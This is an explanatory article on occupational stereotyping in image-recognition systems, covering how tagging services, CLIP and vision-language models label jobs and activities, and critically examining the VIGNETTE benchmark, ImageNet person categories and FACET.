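# Occupational stereotyping in image recognition: which jobs and activities AI systems identify correctly

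## How an image model names a person's job or activity

Image-recognition systems describe photographs in words, which companies use to make photo libraries searchable, place advertisements and moderate uploads. Many of the photographs show people at work, and a system may name a job ("nurse", "farmer") or an activity ("cooking", "cycling"). Occupational stereotyping occurs when the answer follows a shared belief about what kind of person does a job, or what people in that job are like, instead of the picture. Researchers had studied such associations for several years, mostly those between gender and jobs. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then reported that the models it tested identified doctors and pilots correctly but made errors with coal miners, farming and plumbing. The meaning of such an error depends on how the system arrives at its answer, and systems do this in three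 main ways.

### Tagging services

A tagging service chooses labels for an image from a vocabulary that its maker fixed in advance. Amazon's tagging service, Rekognition, has thousands of labels for objects, scenes and concepts, including "Bride" and "Guitarist", according to *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. Google's equivalent has more than 10,000 labels for people, things, places and activities, according to Firebase's *Image Labeling* page.

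Each label has its own confidence score from 0 to 100, and a high score for one label does not lower another's. In AWS's example of a tropical beach, "Water" scores 99 and "Palm Tree" 35, for a total above 100. The service omits labels that score below a threshold, which is 55 unless the customer changes it, so by default it would omit "Palm Tree". For a photograph of a coal miner, it might return "Person" and "Helmet" but no occupation, either because its vocabulary has no label for miners or because that label scored too low. Since July 2021, customers have been able to check which reason applies by downloading the full list of labels. AWS (2021) also added a form for requesting missing labels.

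### Models that score captions

CLIP, a widely copied model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed set of labels. The user writes the list of occupations or activities from which CLIP chooses. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes two networks that OpenAI trained together. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them on batches of 32,768 images with their captions, pushing the vectors of each true pair together and the vectors of mismatched pairs apart.

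Zero-shot classification, which means choosing the best-fitting label without any training on that particular list, reuses this machinery. The user puts each label into a template such as "A photo of a farmer." and the text network turns the sentence into a vector. The template helps because a bare word can be ambiguous. OpenAI's researchers give the case of "boxer", which names a breed of dog in one test set and could as easily mean an athlete. CLIP then compares the image vector with each caption vector by the cosine of the angle between them, a number that reaches 1 when the two point the same way. The probability of label c is

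p(c) = exp(s · cos(x, t_c)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(x, t_j))

where x is the image vector, t_c the vector of the caption for label c, and s a scale. The sum runs over every label j in the list, so the probabilities always add up to 1. OpenAI let training set the scale but capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the rule with s equal to 100.

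To illustrate the rule, suppose a photograph shows someone bending over a row of plants and the list has three labels.

| Label | Cosine (invented) | Probability with all three labels | Probability without "gardener" |
|---|---|---|---|
| farmer | 0.24 | 27% | 95% |
| gardener | 0.25 | 72% | not in the list |
| hiker | 0.21 | 1% | 5% |

With the full list, the model labels the picture "gardener". Without that label, it picks "farmer" at 95%. At a scale of 100, each difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7. "Farmer" is about twenty times as likely as "hiker" whether or not "gardener" is on the list, and removing "gardener" only divides its share of the probability between the other two. The 95% therefore means that "farmer" fits the picture better than "hiker", not that there is a 95% chance the person farms. If "hiker" were the only label left, it would get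 100%, because the rule cannot return "none of these".

OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on 515 frames from surveillance cameras, giving it at least six captions to choose from for each, and it picked the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose that caption 40.7% of the time. They also had CLIP label 10,000 photographs of faces from a list that included "thief" and "criminal". It gave about 18% of people under 20 a crime-related label, but that share dropped drastically when they added "child" to the list. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), concluded that the model's biases can change with the choice of categories.

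The list of job labels a model chooses from can affect how well it appears to recognise an occupation, regardless of any prejudice. Farmers resemble gardeners and landscapers, while pilots resemble few other workers. Farmers will therefore look harder to recognise if the list includes gardener and landscaper than if it leaves them out.

### Models that answer questions

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Some, such as CLIP, match images with text. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, can answer questions about a picture because they include a large language model, which receives the encoded image and writes a reply. A user can ask such a model what job the pictured person does as an open question, with a few options, or with a long list of labels.

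These ways of asking give very different scores. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 625 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. The model scored 99.6% when it chose from four options and the three wrong ones were random. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that another model tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names. Four options with random wrong answers are the easiest of these formats, so errors on an occupation test of that kind deserve more notice than errors on a long list.

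Unlike CLIP, these models can reply with something outside the list. In the same study, GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of images and the open model LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%, even though the prompt told them to choose from the list. Many graders count every such reply as an error. Kisel and colleagues instead matched each reply to the nearest class name by comparing text vectors, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% on the original ImageNet labels. The grading rule could easily matter for jobs, because a grader that looks for the exact word would mark "agricultural worker" wrong when the answer key has "farmer", even though the model made no mistake about the picture.

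A real error can arise outside the part of the model that processes the image. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, found that GPT-4 named 60.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly from a list, against 79.2% for the best CLIP-type model they tried. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a smaller model, LLaVA-1.5, and it reached 77.1%. LLaVA-1.5's own answers had reached at most 47.6%, so the model held information that its answers did not reflect. The gap has narrowed since, and Kisel and colleagues attribute much of it to faulty labels and scoring, but a model may still encode a picture well and produce the wrong word for it.

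### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of all test pictures that a system labels correctly. Recall is the share of pictures in a single class that it labels correctly, such as the share of pictures of nurses that it labels "nurse". High accuracy can hide very low recall for one class. On *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026), a bilingual test of vision-language models, scores for recognising professions range from 0.89 to 0.96. A model could score 0.95 by making occasional errors on every profession or, on a test of twenty equally frequent professions, by getting nineteen right every time and one wrong every time.

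The recall gap is the difference in recall for one class between two groups of people, so a gap of zero means equal performance. If a system labels 90 of 100 women nurses "nurse" but only 75 of 100 men nurses, the gap is 15 points. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) use this measure in *FACET*, a set of 32,000 annotated images with 52 classes of people. FACET's annotators recorded perceived gender, the gender a viewer attributes to a pictured person from appearance, because a photograph cannot establish the person's own gender.

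Recall doesn't count false positives, so a gap in recall can be misleading. A system that labelled every woman in hospital scrubs "nurse" would have perfect recall for women nurses, but it would also mislabel every woman doctor in scrubs. Wrong labels have to be checked as well to tell whether a model recognises women nurses well or overuses "nurse" for women.

All these figures should be compared with the score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 0.1% with a thousand. A score of 40% is therefore poor with four options but impressive with a thousand. The figures also depend on the answer key. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel images from 625 of the ImageNet classes, the new labels did not include the original one for 9.6% of the images. Answer keys for jobs are probably even less reliable, because the people who write them often have to guess.

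### Occupation and activity

An occupation is a lasting role, while an activity is what a picture shows someone doing. The American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, asks about the two separately. One question asks for the person's main occupation, with "entry-level plumber" as a sample answer, and another asks for the person's most important activities or duties, such as "assemble and install pipe sections". The PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of research measures, reproduces both questions.

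A photograph of someone joining pipes doesn't show whether they do it for a living, since householders mend leaks too, and a plumber eating lunch is still a plumber. A viewer or a model has to infer the job from clues. Uniforms, tools and workplaces are good ones, and a captain's uniform on a person at the controls of an airliner leaves little doubt. Other pictures are ambiguous. Gustafson and colleagues allowed their annotators to give a person two classes partly because someone in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse. A model that must give one answer may rely on the person's apparent gender or age, which is a bad clue.

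Naming an activity takes less inference than naming a job, but it still takes some. Raj and colleagues chose only activities that a viewer can observe, leaving out ones like daydreaming. Reading looks much the same wherever it happens, but farming includes ploughing, milking and mending fences, and a single image shows at most a moment of one of these.

### Occupational status

Occupational status, or prestige, is the social standing of a job. In the United States, the main measure of it comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In the 2012 survey, each respondent placed 90 cards with job titles on a ladder of nine boxes according to the job's social standing, from 1 at the bottom to 9 at the top (Smith and Son, 2014, *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey*). Together, 1,001 people rated 860 titles.

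Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 12.5 × (rating − 1). An airline pilot, with a mean rating of 6.6, gets 70. A bricklayer (4.2) gets 40, a blasting powder carrier in a mine (3.7) about 34 and a carwash attendant (2.9) about 24. The published scores also correct for some raters being more generous than others. Because the scores bunch around the middle, Hout and colleagues prefer to use the percentage of raters who place a job at 5 or higher. They also build a socioeconomic index from the share of each occupation's workers who have at least some college education and the share who earn $45,000 or more a year. The two shares count about equally in predicting prestige.

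Such scales let a researcher check whether recall rises with status across many jobs, which is sounder than picking out a few striking examples. However, the ratings come from American adults in 2012, and some jobs were obscure even to them. About 17% of those asked gave no rating to a sandfill operator in a mine. More important, a prestige score does not measure what a job looks like. Pilots rank high, but they also wear uniforms and sit in cockpits, so one would expect good recall for pilots whether status mattered or only appearance did.

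### Three different faults

Talk of occupational bias in image recognition runs together three faults that call for different tests.

A system can mislabel a job that the picture clearly shows, such as by calling someone driving a combine harvester a "gardener". Comparing recall across jobs will reveal these errors, as long as the pictures contain enough evidence for a careful person to identify the job.

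A system can also label some workers less accurately than others in the same job. Suppose it returns "farmer" for men on tractors and something else for women on the same tractors. Its average recall for farmers might still be high if most of the test pictures show men. Detecting the problem requires measuring the recall gap, which is the difference in recall between groups within the job.

Finally, a system can assign a job when nothing in the picture indicates one. A plain portrait has no correct occupational label, so accuracy and recall do not apply, and testers have to count which jobs the system assigns to which people. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports an early test of this type, in which CLIP scored photographs of members of the US Congress against 300 occupations. At a probability threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to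 appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At a threshold of 4%, the most likely labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". The threshold changed only which labels a user would see, since CLIP had assigned the low-probability labels in both cases. CLIP divides a total probability of 100% among the labels it is given, so when they are all occupations, it assigns one to every face.

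## Doctors and pilots against coal miners and farming: the VIGNETTE benchmark

The contrast between doctors and coal miners comes from VIGNETTE, a benchmark that Raj and colleagues first posted in 2025 and published at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It gives vision-language models pictures of two people side by side, with four groups of questions. The "factuality" questions are about what each person is doing and who is doing a given activity. The other three groups are about who is better at an activity or enjoys it more, which person has a trait such as honesty, and whom to choose for a role. Those questions have no right answers, so only the factuality questions test recognition.

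### Making the pictures

Raj and colleagues collected terms for social groups from four earlier datasets and kept 167, which they call identities. The terms fall under eight headings, such as nationality, religion and physical traits. The largest heading, socioeconomic status, has 54 terms. About forty of those are jobs, from physician and pilot to plumber, farmer and trash collector. The rest include "rich", "rural", "mafia" and "ghetto". Coal miners are listed as "coal mines".

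Each term had to be something a picture can show. Human annotators and GPT-4o judged this separately, and when both found a term ambiguous, the researchers counted it as suitable. This generous rule could admit a word like "ghetto", which names a neighbourhood and implies no particular look for a person.

The researchers picked 75 activities by hand from a long list written by a language model. They sorted these with a scheme that Dagfinn As published in 1978 for describing how people spend their time. Nine activities are necessary (such as eating and sleeping), nine are contracted, which means paid or otherwise obligatory (such as teaching and programming), and eight are committed, which means unpaid duties (such as ironing). The other 49 are free time.

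They then paired every identity with every activity and used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to draw each pair. The prompt was "An [identity] engaged in [activity], with their face visible", and nearly every combination had a male and a female version. This produced 24,675 pictures, including doctors farming, coal miners doing yoga and farmers giving presentations.

In ordinary photographs farmers are usually farming, so a model can guess the activity from the job or the job from the activity. Crossing jobs with activities has the advantage of making such guesses nearly always wrong in VIGNETTE, but it also changes what the scores mean. None of the 75 activities is mining, flying an aircraft or treating patients, so no prompt describes a miner, a pilot or a doctor at work. Of the 329 pictures of farming, only two came from a prompt for a farmer. The low score for farming is therefore a result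 about people of all kinds doing farm work, and provides almost no evidence about farmers.

The researchers first tried to have a generator draw two people in one scene, but it often left out features or drew the wrong activity, so they joined single pictures side by side and blurred the seam. They only paired people from the same heading, so a doctor can appear beside a plumber but not beside a Buddhist. They made more than 30 million pairs from 24,675 pictures. One picture of a male coal miner plumbing appears in 3,975 of the pairs used for the factuality questions. If FLUX drew that picture badly, the fault can count against coal miners and plumbing thousands of times.

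### The questions and the score

A typical question is "What is the coal miner doing?" The model chooses between the activity in the prompt and three others drawn at random. When the two people are doing different things, the model also gets questions about who is doing one of the activities, with the two identities, "both" and "none" as options. Software restricts the model to the listed options for each question.

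The model has to match a job named in the question or the options, such as "coal miner", to one of the two people. No question asks it to name a job itself, which would be harder and is what most people would imagine on hearing that a model "correctly identified" doctors.

The "what" questions rarely require distinguishing between the two people. Because the wrong options are random, the other person's activity appears among them only about 4% of the time (3 chances in 74). Usually only one option matches anything in the picture, so a model that mixed up the two people would still answer correctly. The "who" questions depend entirely on telling the two people apart. Errors on coal miners therefore probably come mostly from the "who" questions, while errors on farming could come from either type. The published results combine the two types.

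The same arithmetic limits the problem with label lists. "Gardening" appears as a wrong option for a picture of farming only about 4% of the time, so confusion between the two can explain very little of the low score for farming. Raj and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated options, arguing that a model that can't tell programming from cooking has a worse fault than one that confuses tennis with badminton.

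They summarise the answers with a measure called selection frequency. For identity i it is

S(i) = (1 / |A_i|) · Σ_a [ n_response(i, a) / n_option(i, a) ] × 100

where A_i is the set of activities in which the identity appeared, n_option counts how often the identity was an option for activity a, and n_response counts how often the model chose it. The formula takes the percentage for each activity and averages over activities. For factuality, the researchers treat a higher S as a sign of fewer errors.

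That reading has a problem because the formula, as printed, counts every choice of an identity, right or wrong. In the "who" questions, each identity is an option twice per pair, once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions about doctors paired with coal miners, and the doctor is the right answer to half of them.

| Model (invented) | Score for doctor | Score for coal miner | Questions answered correctly |
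|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Sure of 80 answers, picks "doctor" for the other 20 | 60 | 40 | 90% |

The worse model gives doctors a higher score than a perfect model would. Its only fault is that it chooses "doctor" when unsure. The researchers' code may count only correct choices, which would bring the measure closer to recall, but the model would still look better at doctors (100% recall) than at miners (80%). Its tendency to choose "doctor" is a bias, and arguably an occupational stereotype, but it does not mean that the model is better at recognizing doctors.

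### What the three models got right

Raj and colleagues put the factuality questions to three open models from 2024, all small by current standards: the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 that accepts images, and a version of DeepSeek-VL2 that activates about 4.5 billion parameters at a time. In the pooled results, the models identified doctors and pilots correctly and made errors with "ghetto", coal miner and chef. They scored high on reading, hiking, cycling, playing sports, stargazing and sunbathing, and consistently low on delivering packages, plumbing, praying, painting and farming.

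The paper gives no number for any of these. It refers readers to a public GitHub repository for results by identity and activity, so the paper alone doesn't show whether doctors lead coal miners by two points or by forty. The researchers use Fisher's exact test to mark results as statistically significant, but the test assumes that answers are independent, and thousands of questions share each picture. With that many questions, even a tiny gap could count as significant.

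The pooled results also hide differences between models. LLaVA-1.6 had the best factuality scores in all eight categories, while DeepSeek-VL2 did worst, particularly on socioeconomic status and religion. The contrast between doctors and miners could therefore come largely from one weak model.

The researchers put some of the questions to Llama-3.2 in three phrasings, such as "What is [identity] doing?" and "What task is [identity] performing?", which gives a rough idea of how often the models went wrong. All three answers matched for 68% of the "what" questions and 63% of the "who" questions. The researchers conclude that the prompts are robust, but these are questions of fact, so when three answers to the same question differ, at least one is wrong. If "partial match" means that two of the three answers agreed, at least 13% of Llama-3.2's answers to the "what" questions and 15% of its answers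 to the "who" questions were wrong. The true rates could be much higher, since three matching answers can all be wrong.

That is a lot of errors for such an easy format, in which GPT-4o was almost never wrong about ImageNet pictures. Llama-3.2 is a weaker model, which may fully explain the errors, but some of the pictures may not show what the answer key requires.

### Whether status explains the pattern

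Raj and colleagues describe the jobs that the models recognised well as "high-status professions" and the identities that the models recognised poorly as "low-status or rural-associated". If this interpretation is right, the models recognise people better the more society respects them.

The evidence for this pattern is five identities out of 54. One of them, "ghetto", is not a job, and another, chef, is a skilled occupation with no obvious connection to the countryside. That leaves only doctor and pilot to compare with coal miner, and the researchers don't report a correlation between recognition and any scale of prestige. Clothing could also explain the result for doctors and pilots, because FLUX can draw a white coat or a captain's cap on someone who is sunbathing. A miner's helmet and lamp are distinctive too, but an image generator may be more likely to leave them out when the prompt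 calls for a miner doing yoga.

VIGNETTE includes jobs that could separate these explanations. If status matters most, lawyers should score well and trash collectors, janitors and maids badly. If clothing matters most, firefighters and soldiers should do about as well as pilots, while lawyers and clerks, who dress like other office workers, should do badly. The scores for these jobs would be much more informative than the ones the paper mentions.

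The other headings don't line up with status very well. Scores were high for athletic and healthy people and low for disabled people, and they were low for Sikhs even with a turban as a clue, which fits the researchers' view that models recognise socially dominant groups best. But it's hard to see a social ranking in the high scores for Russian and French people and the low scores for German and Greek people. Scores were also low for people with glasses and clean-shaven people. "Clean-shaven" might be difficult simply because it describes something missing from a face, which gives a model little help when the other person in the pair has no beard either.

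All six activities the models did well on are in the paper's free-time category, but painting is the only one of the five they did badly on that is. Of the other four, delivering packages is classed as contracted time, and plumbing, praying and farming as committed time, so the researchers' scheme treats plumbing and farming as unpaid duties rather than jobs. This pattern is at best suggestive evidence that the models recognise leisure better than work. Because 49 of the 75 activities are free time, there is about a 7% chance that six picked at random would all be free time, and about a 5% chance that at least four of five would not be. The researchers also chose which examples to mention. Programming, teaching and welding, which are clearly paid work, are in neither group.

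How the activities look may matter more than their status. Stargazing comes with a night sky and sunbathing usually with a beach. Farming could be almost anything done outdoors with plants, animals or machines. "Painting" may mean painting a canvas or a wall, and someone praying may look like someone sitting still. Status also does not explain praying well, since praying is not work.

Chefs may pose a separate problem because cooking is one of the 75 activities, so a model that associates chefs with cooking can make mistakes with them that it wouldn't make with pilots. Shown a chef asleep, it might choose "cooking" if that is an option. Shown a chef fishing beside a waiter who is cooking, it might answer that the chef is the one cooking. This would be occupational stereotyping in the strict sense, unrelated to status. It could affect only a few questions in every hundred, though, so whether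 it explains the chefs' lower scores depends on how large the gap was.

### When the picture is at fault

The answer key for VIGNETTE comes from the prompts used to generate the images. If the prompt asked for a coal miner plumbing, the correct answer is "plumbing", whatever FLUX drew. Suppose FLUX drew a man in a helmet holding a torch against a metal pipe, and the options are plumbing, welding metal, flying a kite and praying. A model that answers "welding metal" has described the picture reasonably well but is marked wrong, and the error counts in the averages for both plumbing and coal miners. Sets of real photographs such as FACET mostly avoid this problem because annotators label each picture after looking at it.

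Image generators do not always follow their prompts. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of mistake and had people judge whether the images from five generators followed them. FLUX.1-dev, which made VIGNETTE's pictures, did best, following 72% of the prompts on human actions and 52% of those on action and motion. It followed only 7% of the prompts that reversed a normal relationship between things, so it may also struggle with VIGNETTE's unusual combinations, although a beggar building a robot is much less strange than most of what those prompts asked for. Hayes and colleagues designed their prompts to cause failures, while VIGNETTE's are short and simple, so FLUX.1-dev's failure rate on VIGNETTE should be a good deal lower than 28%.

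FLUX also stereotypes occupations. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) used it to generate portraits of five kinds of hospital worker, with 100 images for each job and wording. All of the nurses were women, as were 91% of the paramedics and 77% of the surgeons, while 73% of the cardiologists were men. Changing one word in the prompt raised the share of men among surgeons from 5% in "beautiful" portraits to 67% in "corporate" ones. VIGNETTE's prompts specify the person's gender, so this skew can't have distorted its results directly, but they leave clothing, age and background to FLUX. If FLUX depicts doctors more distinctively than people from the ghetto, any viewer will recognise its doctors more easily. A vision-language model trained on similar web images may have learned the same stereotypes, in which case the benchmark partly measures how closely the two models'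 stereotypes match.

The researchers had two doctoral students check 1,200 of the single pictures for such faults. One judged that 1,084 showed the intended identity, such as doctor, clerk or Greek, and the other judged that 1,103 did. They gave the same answer for about 91% of the pictures, but given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only moderate at 0.48. The students agreed much more on whether the pictures showed the activity, with a kappa of 0.82.

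The students said they had used objects as clues for about 74% of pictures and clothing for about 70%. This is a problem for a test that shows people away from their jobs. In a picture of a miner playing chess, the objects are a board and pieces, so the miner has to be recognisable from a helmet or dirty overalls, which people don't normally wear to play chess.

Both students judged that the activity was missing from 6.3% of the pictures, or about 76 of the 1,200. These failures would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over the 75 activities. But each activity has only 16 pictures, so 76 bad ones could spoil nearly every picture of five activities and leave the other seventy untouched. The real distribution is surely somewhere in between. Without a breakdown by activity, there's no way to know how much of the low score for plumbing or farming is due to FLUX failing to draw the activity.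 The students also found ambiguous or confusing features in almost a fifth of the pictures.

In another check relevant to jobs, annotators looked at 1,200 joined pairs, were given the two identity labels, and had to say which person was which. They could not tell the two people apart in 46 of the 161 socioeconomic pairs, or 29%. The share was lower under every other heading except gender, where, strangely, they could not distinguish the man from the woman in 22 of 75 pairs. Guessing on the 46 unclear pairs would give the wrong answer about half the time, so even a viewer as good as the annotators would get only about 86% of the "who" questions right for socioeconomic identities.

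The unclear pairs are unlikely to be spread evenly across jobs. The list includes both "doctor" and "physician", "cop" and "police officer", and "poor" and "poverty stricken". Raj and colleagues report that they removed pairs with overlapping meanings by hand. However, they count 107,325 socioeconomic pairs per gender for people doing the same activity, which is exactly the number of pairs that all 54 terms produce across all 75 activities. Either they removed the overlapping pairs after counting, or some of them stayed in the test.

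Problems like these are common in tests of vision-language models. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) found that wrong labels or ambiguous questions affected up to 42% of examples in some datasets. VIGNETTE seems well below that for activities, but for socioeconomic identities, its share of unclear pairs is fairly close, at 29%.

### The researchers' defence of synthetic images

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic images limit the benchmark's realism. They say their manual checks keep generation faults out of the questions, so wrong answers come only from the models. Most of the pictures passed these checks, but the figures above do not support so strong a claim.

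Their better argument is that real photographs also have faults, and that no existing collection shows 167 kinds of people doing 75 activities. The photo collections they examined had stock-photo quirks, labels that didn't match the picture and people doing something other than the labelled activity. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) supports them, reporting that incidental features of real photographs distort tests of gender bias and that synthetic pictures focused on faces remove many of these features, such as differences in background.

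That advantage, however, depends on keeping the rest of the picture the same. *StylisticBias* (2026), another test built on synthetic images, changed one visual feature at a time and kept the pose, lighting and background as constant as possible, yet it still limits its conclusions to a controlled setting and does not extend them to all real photographs. VIGNETTE lets clothing, lighting and background vary freely. The paper argues that strict control would make the pictures less realistic, since many identities go with particular surroundings. This is a reasonable choice, but it gives up part of the advantage of synthetic images.

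There is also some direct evidence that models react differently to generated pictures. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote captions after seeing a few example images. When the researchers replaced the example photographs with images from FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, caption quality stayed about the same, but most models mentioned gender less often and showed less gender bias when they did mention it. The generated images were only examples, not the images being captioned. The result therefore doesn't show that VIGNETTE's scores would change with photographs, but it makes it risky to assume they wouldn't.

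Raj and colleagues ran two experiments to address the worry. In one, they used a different generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to make 100 pairs of images of people cooking, and found broadly similar patterns. In the other, they compared results on PATA, a collection of real photographs, with results on synthetic pictures of the same groups. The results differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points over 100 comparisons.

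Neither experiment included the factuality questions. Both asked models whom to choose for a role, and the PATA comparison covered ten groups defined by ethnicity and gender, with no occupations among them. The results also match puzzlingly closely. All twenty pairs of percentages for Llama-3.2 agree to within 0.01 of a point, as do nineteen of twenty for GPT-5.2. Different pictures of different people would not normally give such similar results. They might if a model ignored the pictures and answered from the group names in the options, but then the comparison would not be evidence about photographs. Even then, one would expect small differences, because the researchers had the models sample their answers with some randomness.

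### Choosing people for roles

The role questions are also the only part of VIGNETTE that covers newer models. Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Qwen3-VL-30B on 100 pairs of people cooking. They also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on the PATA photographs. The 100 pairs contain only 200 people, so each of the 167 identities would appear about once on average, too few times to show that a model favours or neglects any one of them. None of these models answered the factuality questions, so the finding about doctors and coal miners comes only from the three older models. GPT-4o's near-perfect score in a similar format suggests that newer models would make fewer errors, at least on pictures that match their labels.

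For the role questions, the researchers showed two people doing the same activity and asked something like "Who should I hire as a cook?" The three original models chose plumbers and pastors least. The low score for plumbing is a separate result, based on almost entirely different pictures. It comes from people of every identity doing plumbing, whereas the selection rate for plumbers comes from plumbers doing all 75 activities. A model could recognise every plumber and still prefer to hire someone else. Low status doesn't explain the result for pastors, since few people would put them at the bottom of a social ranking.

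The wording of the options affected these choices too. On a sample of the role questions, the researchers replaced the identity names with "the left person" and "the right person". Many identities kept roughly the same selection rate, but several rose or fell sharply, and some went from being chosen often to rarely or the reverse. The researchers note that the models may confuse left and right, which would add errors. The factuality questions also name the identities, so part of the gap between doctors and coal miners could come from the words rather than the pictures, but the researchers ran this check only on the role questions.

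## Which occupations can be read from a photograph

If the models in VIGNETTE did well on doctors because doctors have a recognisable look, then looks should matter in other tests too. People who assemble image collections have had to consider how recognisable jobs are when deciding which ones to include as labels. Their choices also limit what the scores can show, since the scores don't cover jobs left off the list.

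### Labels that a picture can support

Only three of the 1,000 classes in the familiar version of ImageNet are kinds of people, compared with 2,832 of the 21,841 in the full version. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. ImageNet's builders tried to find photographs for every noun, including some, such as "hobbyist" and "job candidate", that don't describe anything visible.

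Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, cut this list in two steps. First, twelve graduate students flagged any category that was offensive, such as a slur, or that could offend if applied to the wrong person, such as a religion or "thief". They were told to flag a category when in doubt, and they flagged 1,593. VIGNETTE's "mafia" and "ghetto" would very likely have been flagged too.

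Online workers then rated the remaining 1,239 categories for imageability, which psychologists define as "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". The scale ran from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), and the researchers averaged about nine ratings per category. To catch careless raters, they included 20 words with scores set in advance, such as "nurse" and "fighter pilot" at 5 and "delegate" at 1.

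The median score for how easily people could picture a category was 2.60. Only 158 categories reached the researchers' cut-off of 4, and they recommended against training recognition models on the rest. Rock stars scored 4.86, beekeepers 4.6 and cashiers 4.20, but peasants scored only 3.36. Trumpeters and gymnasts also reached the cut-off, while demographers, epidemiologists, piano makers and movers did not. Epidemiologists need far more schooling than cashiers, so a job's standing evidently does not determine how easily people picture it.

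A job that is easy to picture may still be hard to recognise in a photograph. Imageability ratings measure how easily a word brings an image to mind, whereas a recognition system has to find the right word for an image. "Daughter" scored the maximum 5.0, although any girl or woman in a photograph is somebody's daughter. "Programmer" also passed, though most people at a keyboard have some other job. Familiarity affects the ratings as well. "Cotter", a word for a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, about half as much as "peasant", presumably because few raters knew it. An obscure job may therefore get a low score even if it looks distinctive.

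Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model recognises imageable categories more easily. They trained a network from scratch on 143 of the inoffensive categories, with 700 photographs of each, and tested it on 200 more of each. It labelled 55.9% of the test photographs correctly, with 63.8% accuracy in the categories with an imageability score of 4 or more and 53.0% in the others. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories.

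Some exceptions help explain why the link is so weak. Bridegrooms have an imageability of 5.0, but the network recognised only 40% of them, mainly because ImageNet has two bridegroom categories, one for a man at his own wedding and one for a man who has recently married. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, has an imageability of only 2.5, but the network reached 89% accuracy because search engines had supplied pictures of ancient artefacts, which look nothing like photographs of living people.

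Search engines also cause a subtler problem because they return the most distinctive pictures of a job. ImageNet's beekeepers mostly appear with bees. A search would not have returned a photograph of a beekeeper at the supermarket, and the annotators could not have verified one. High accuracy on such a collection means that a model recognises the most typical pictures of a job.

### How FACET arrived at 52 classes

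Gustafson and colleagues started from the same 1,239 inoffensive categories when they built FACET. They considered using the imageability scores but decided against it, because many of the highest-scoring categories named a demographic group or, like "mother", were easy to imagine but hard to verify.

The researchers instead required each class to have at least 500 photographs in the full ImageNet, so that models trained on ImageNet could be tested without changes. Each class also had to be no more than five levels below "person" in WordNet's hierarchy, a limit meant to favour everyday terms such as "doctor" over specialised ones such as "surgeon". The researchers kept mainly to jobs, sports, arts and leisure.

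About thirty of the resulting 52 classes are ordinary jobs, from astronaut to waiter. The rest include backpackers, skateboarders and hospital patients. FACET has doctors and farmers but no pilots, coal miners, chefs or plumbers, so it can test only a small part of VIGNETTE's contrast. A plumber could at best count as a "craftsman" or a "repairman". Lawyers, accountants and engineers are also missing, and the closest class to an office worker is "computer user". The list leaves out most desk jobs, which are probably the hardest to tell apart.

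To find photographs for FACET, the researchers compared the captions and tags of about six million images with words related to each class. Annotators then rejected roughly 80% of the candidates, either because nobody in them matched the class or because more than five people did. The researchers used no recognition models at this stage, since a model's biases could have skewed the selection. Even so, annotators would not have recognised a farmer in a suit at the bank as a farmer, so FACET mostly measures whether models recognise people who look typical of their occupation.

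### Uniforms, tools and settings

Dammu, Feng and Shah (2023), in *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification*, examined what a classifier relies on when it names a job. They started with the occupations that had passed both of Yang's filters and merged similar ones into 40 jobs, so that captains, generals and Navy SEALs all became "military officer". They then retrained the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, on 64,516 ImageNet photographs of these jobs and tested the network on 6,278 others, of which it labelled 80.12% correctly.

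For each picture, the researchers made a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classifier's answer and compared it with the outlines of the objects in the scene. The classifier relied on tools and surroundings as well as the person. These included the racket and ball for a tennis player, cars, a truck and a motorcycle for a traffic officer, and the bench and glove for a baseball player.

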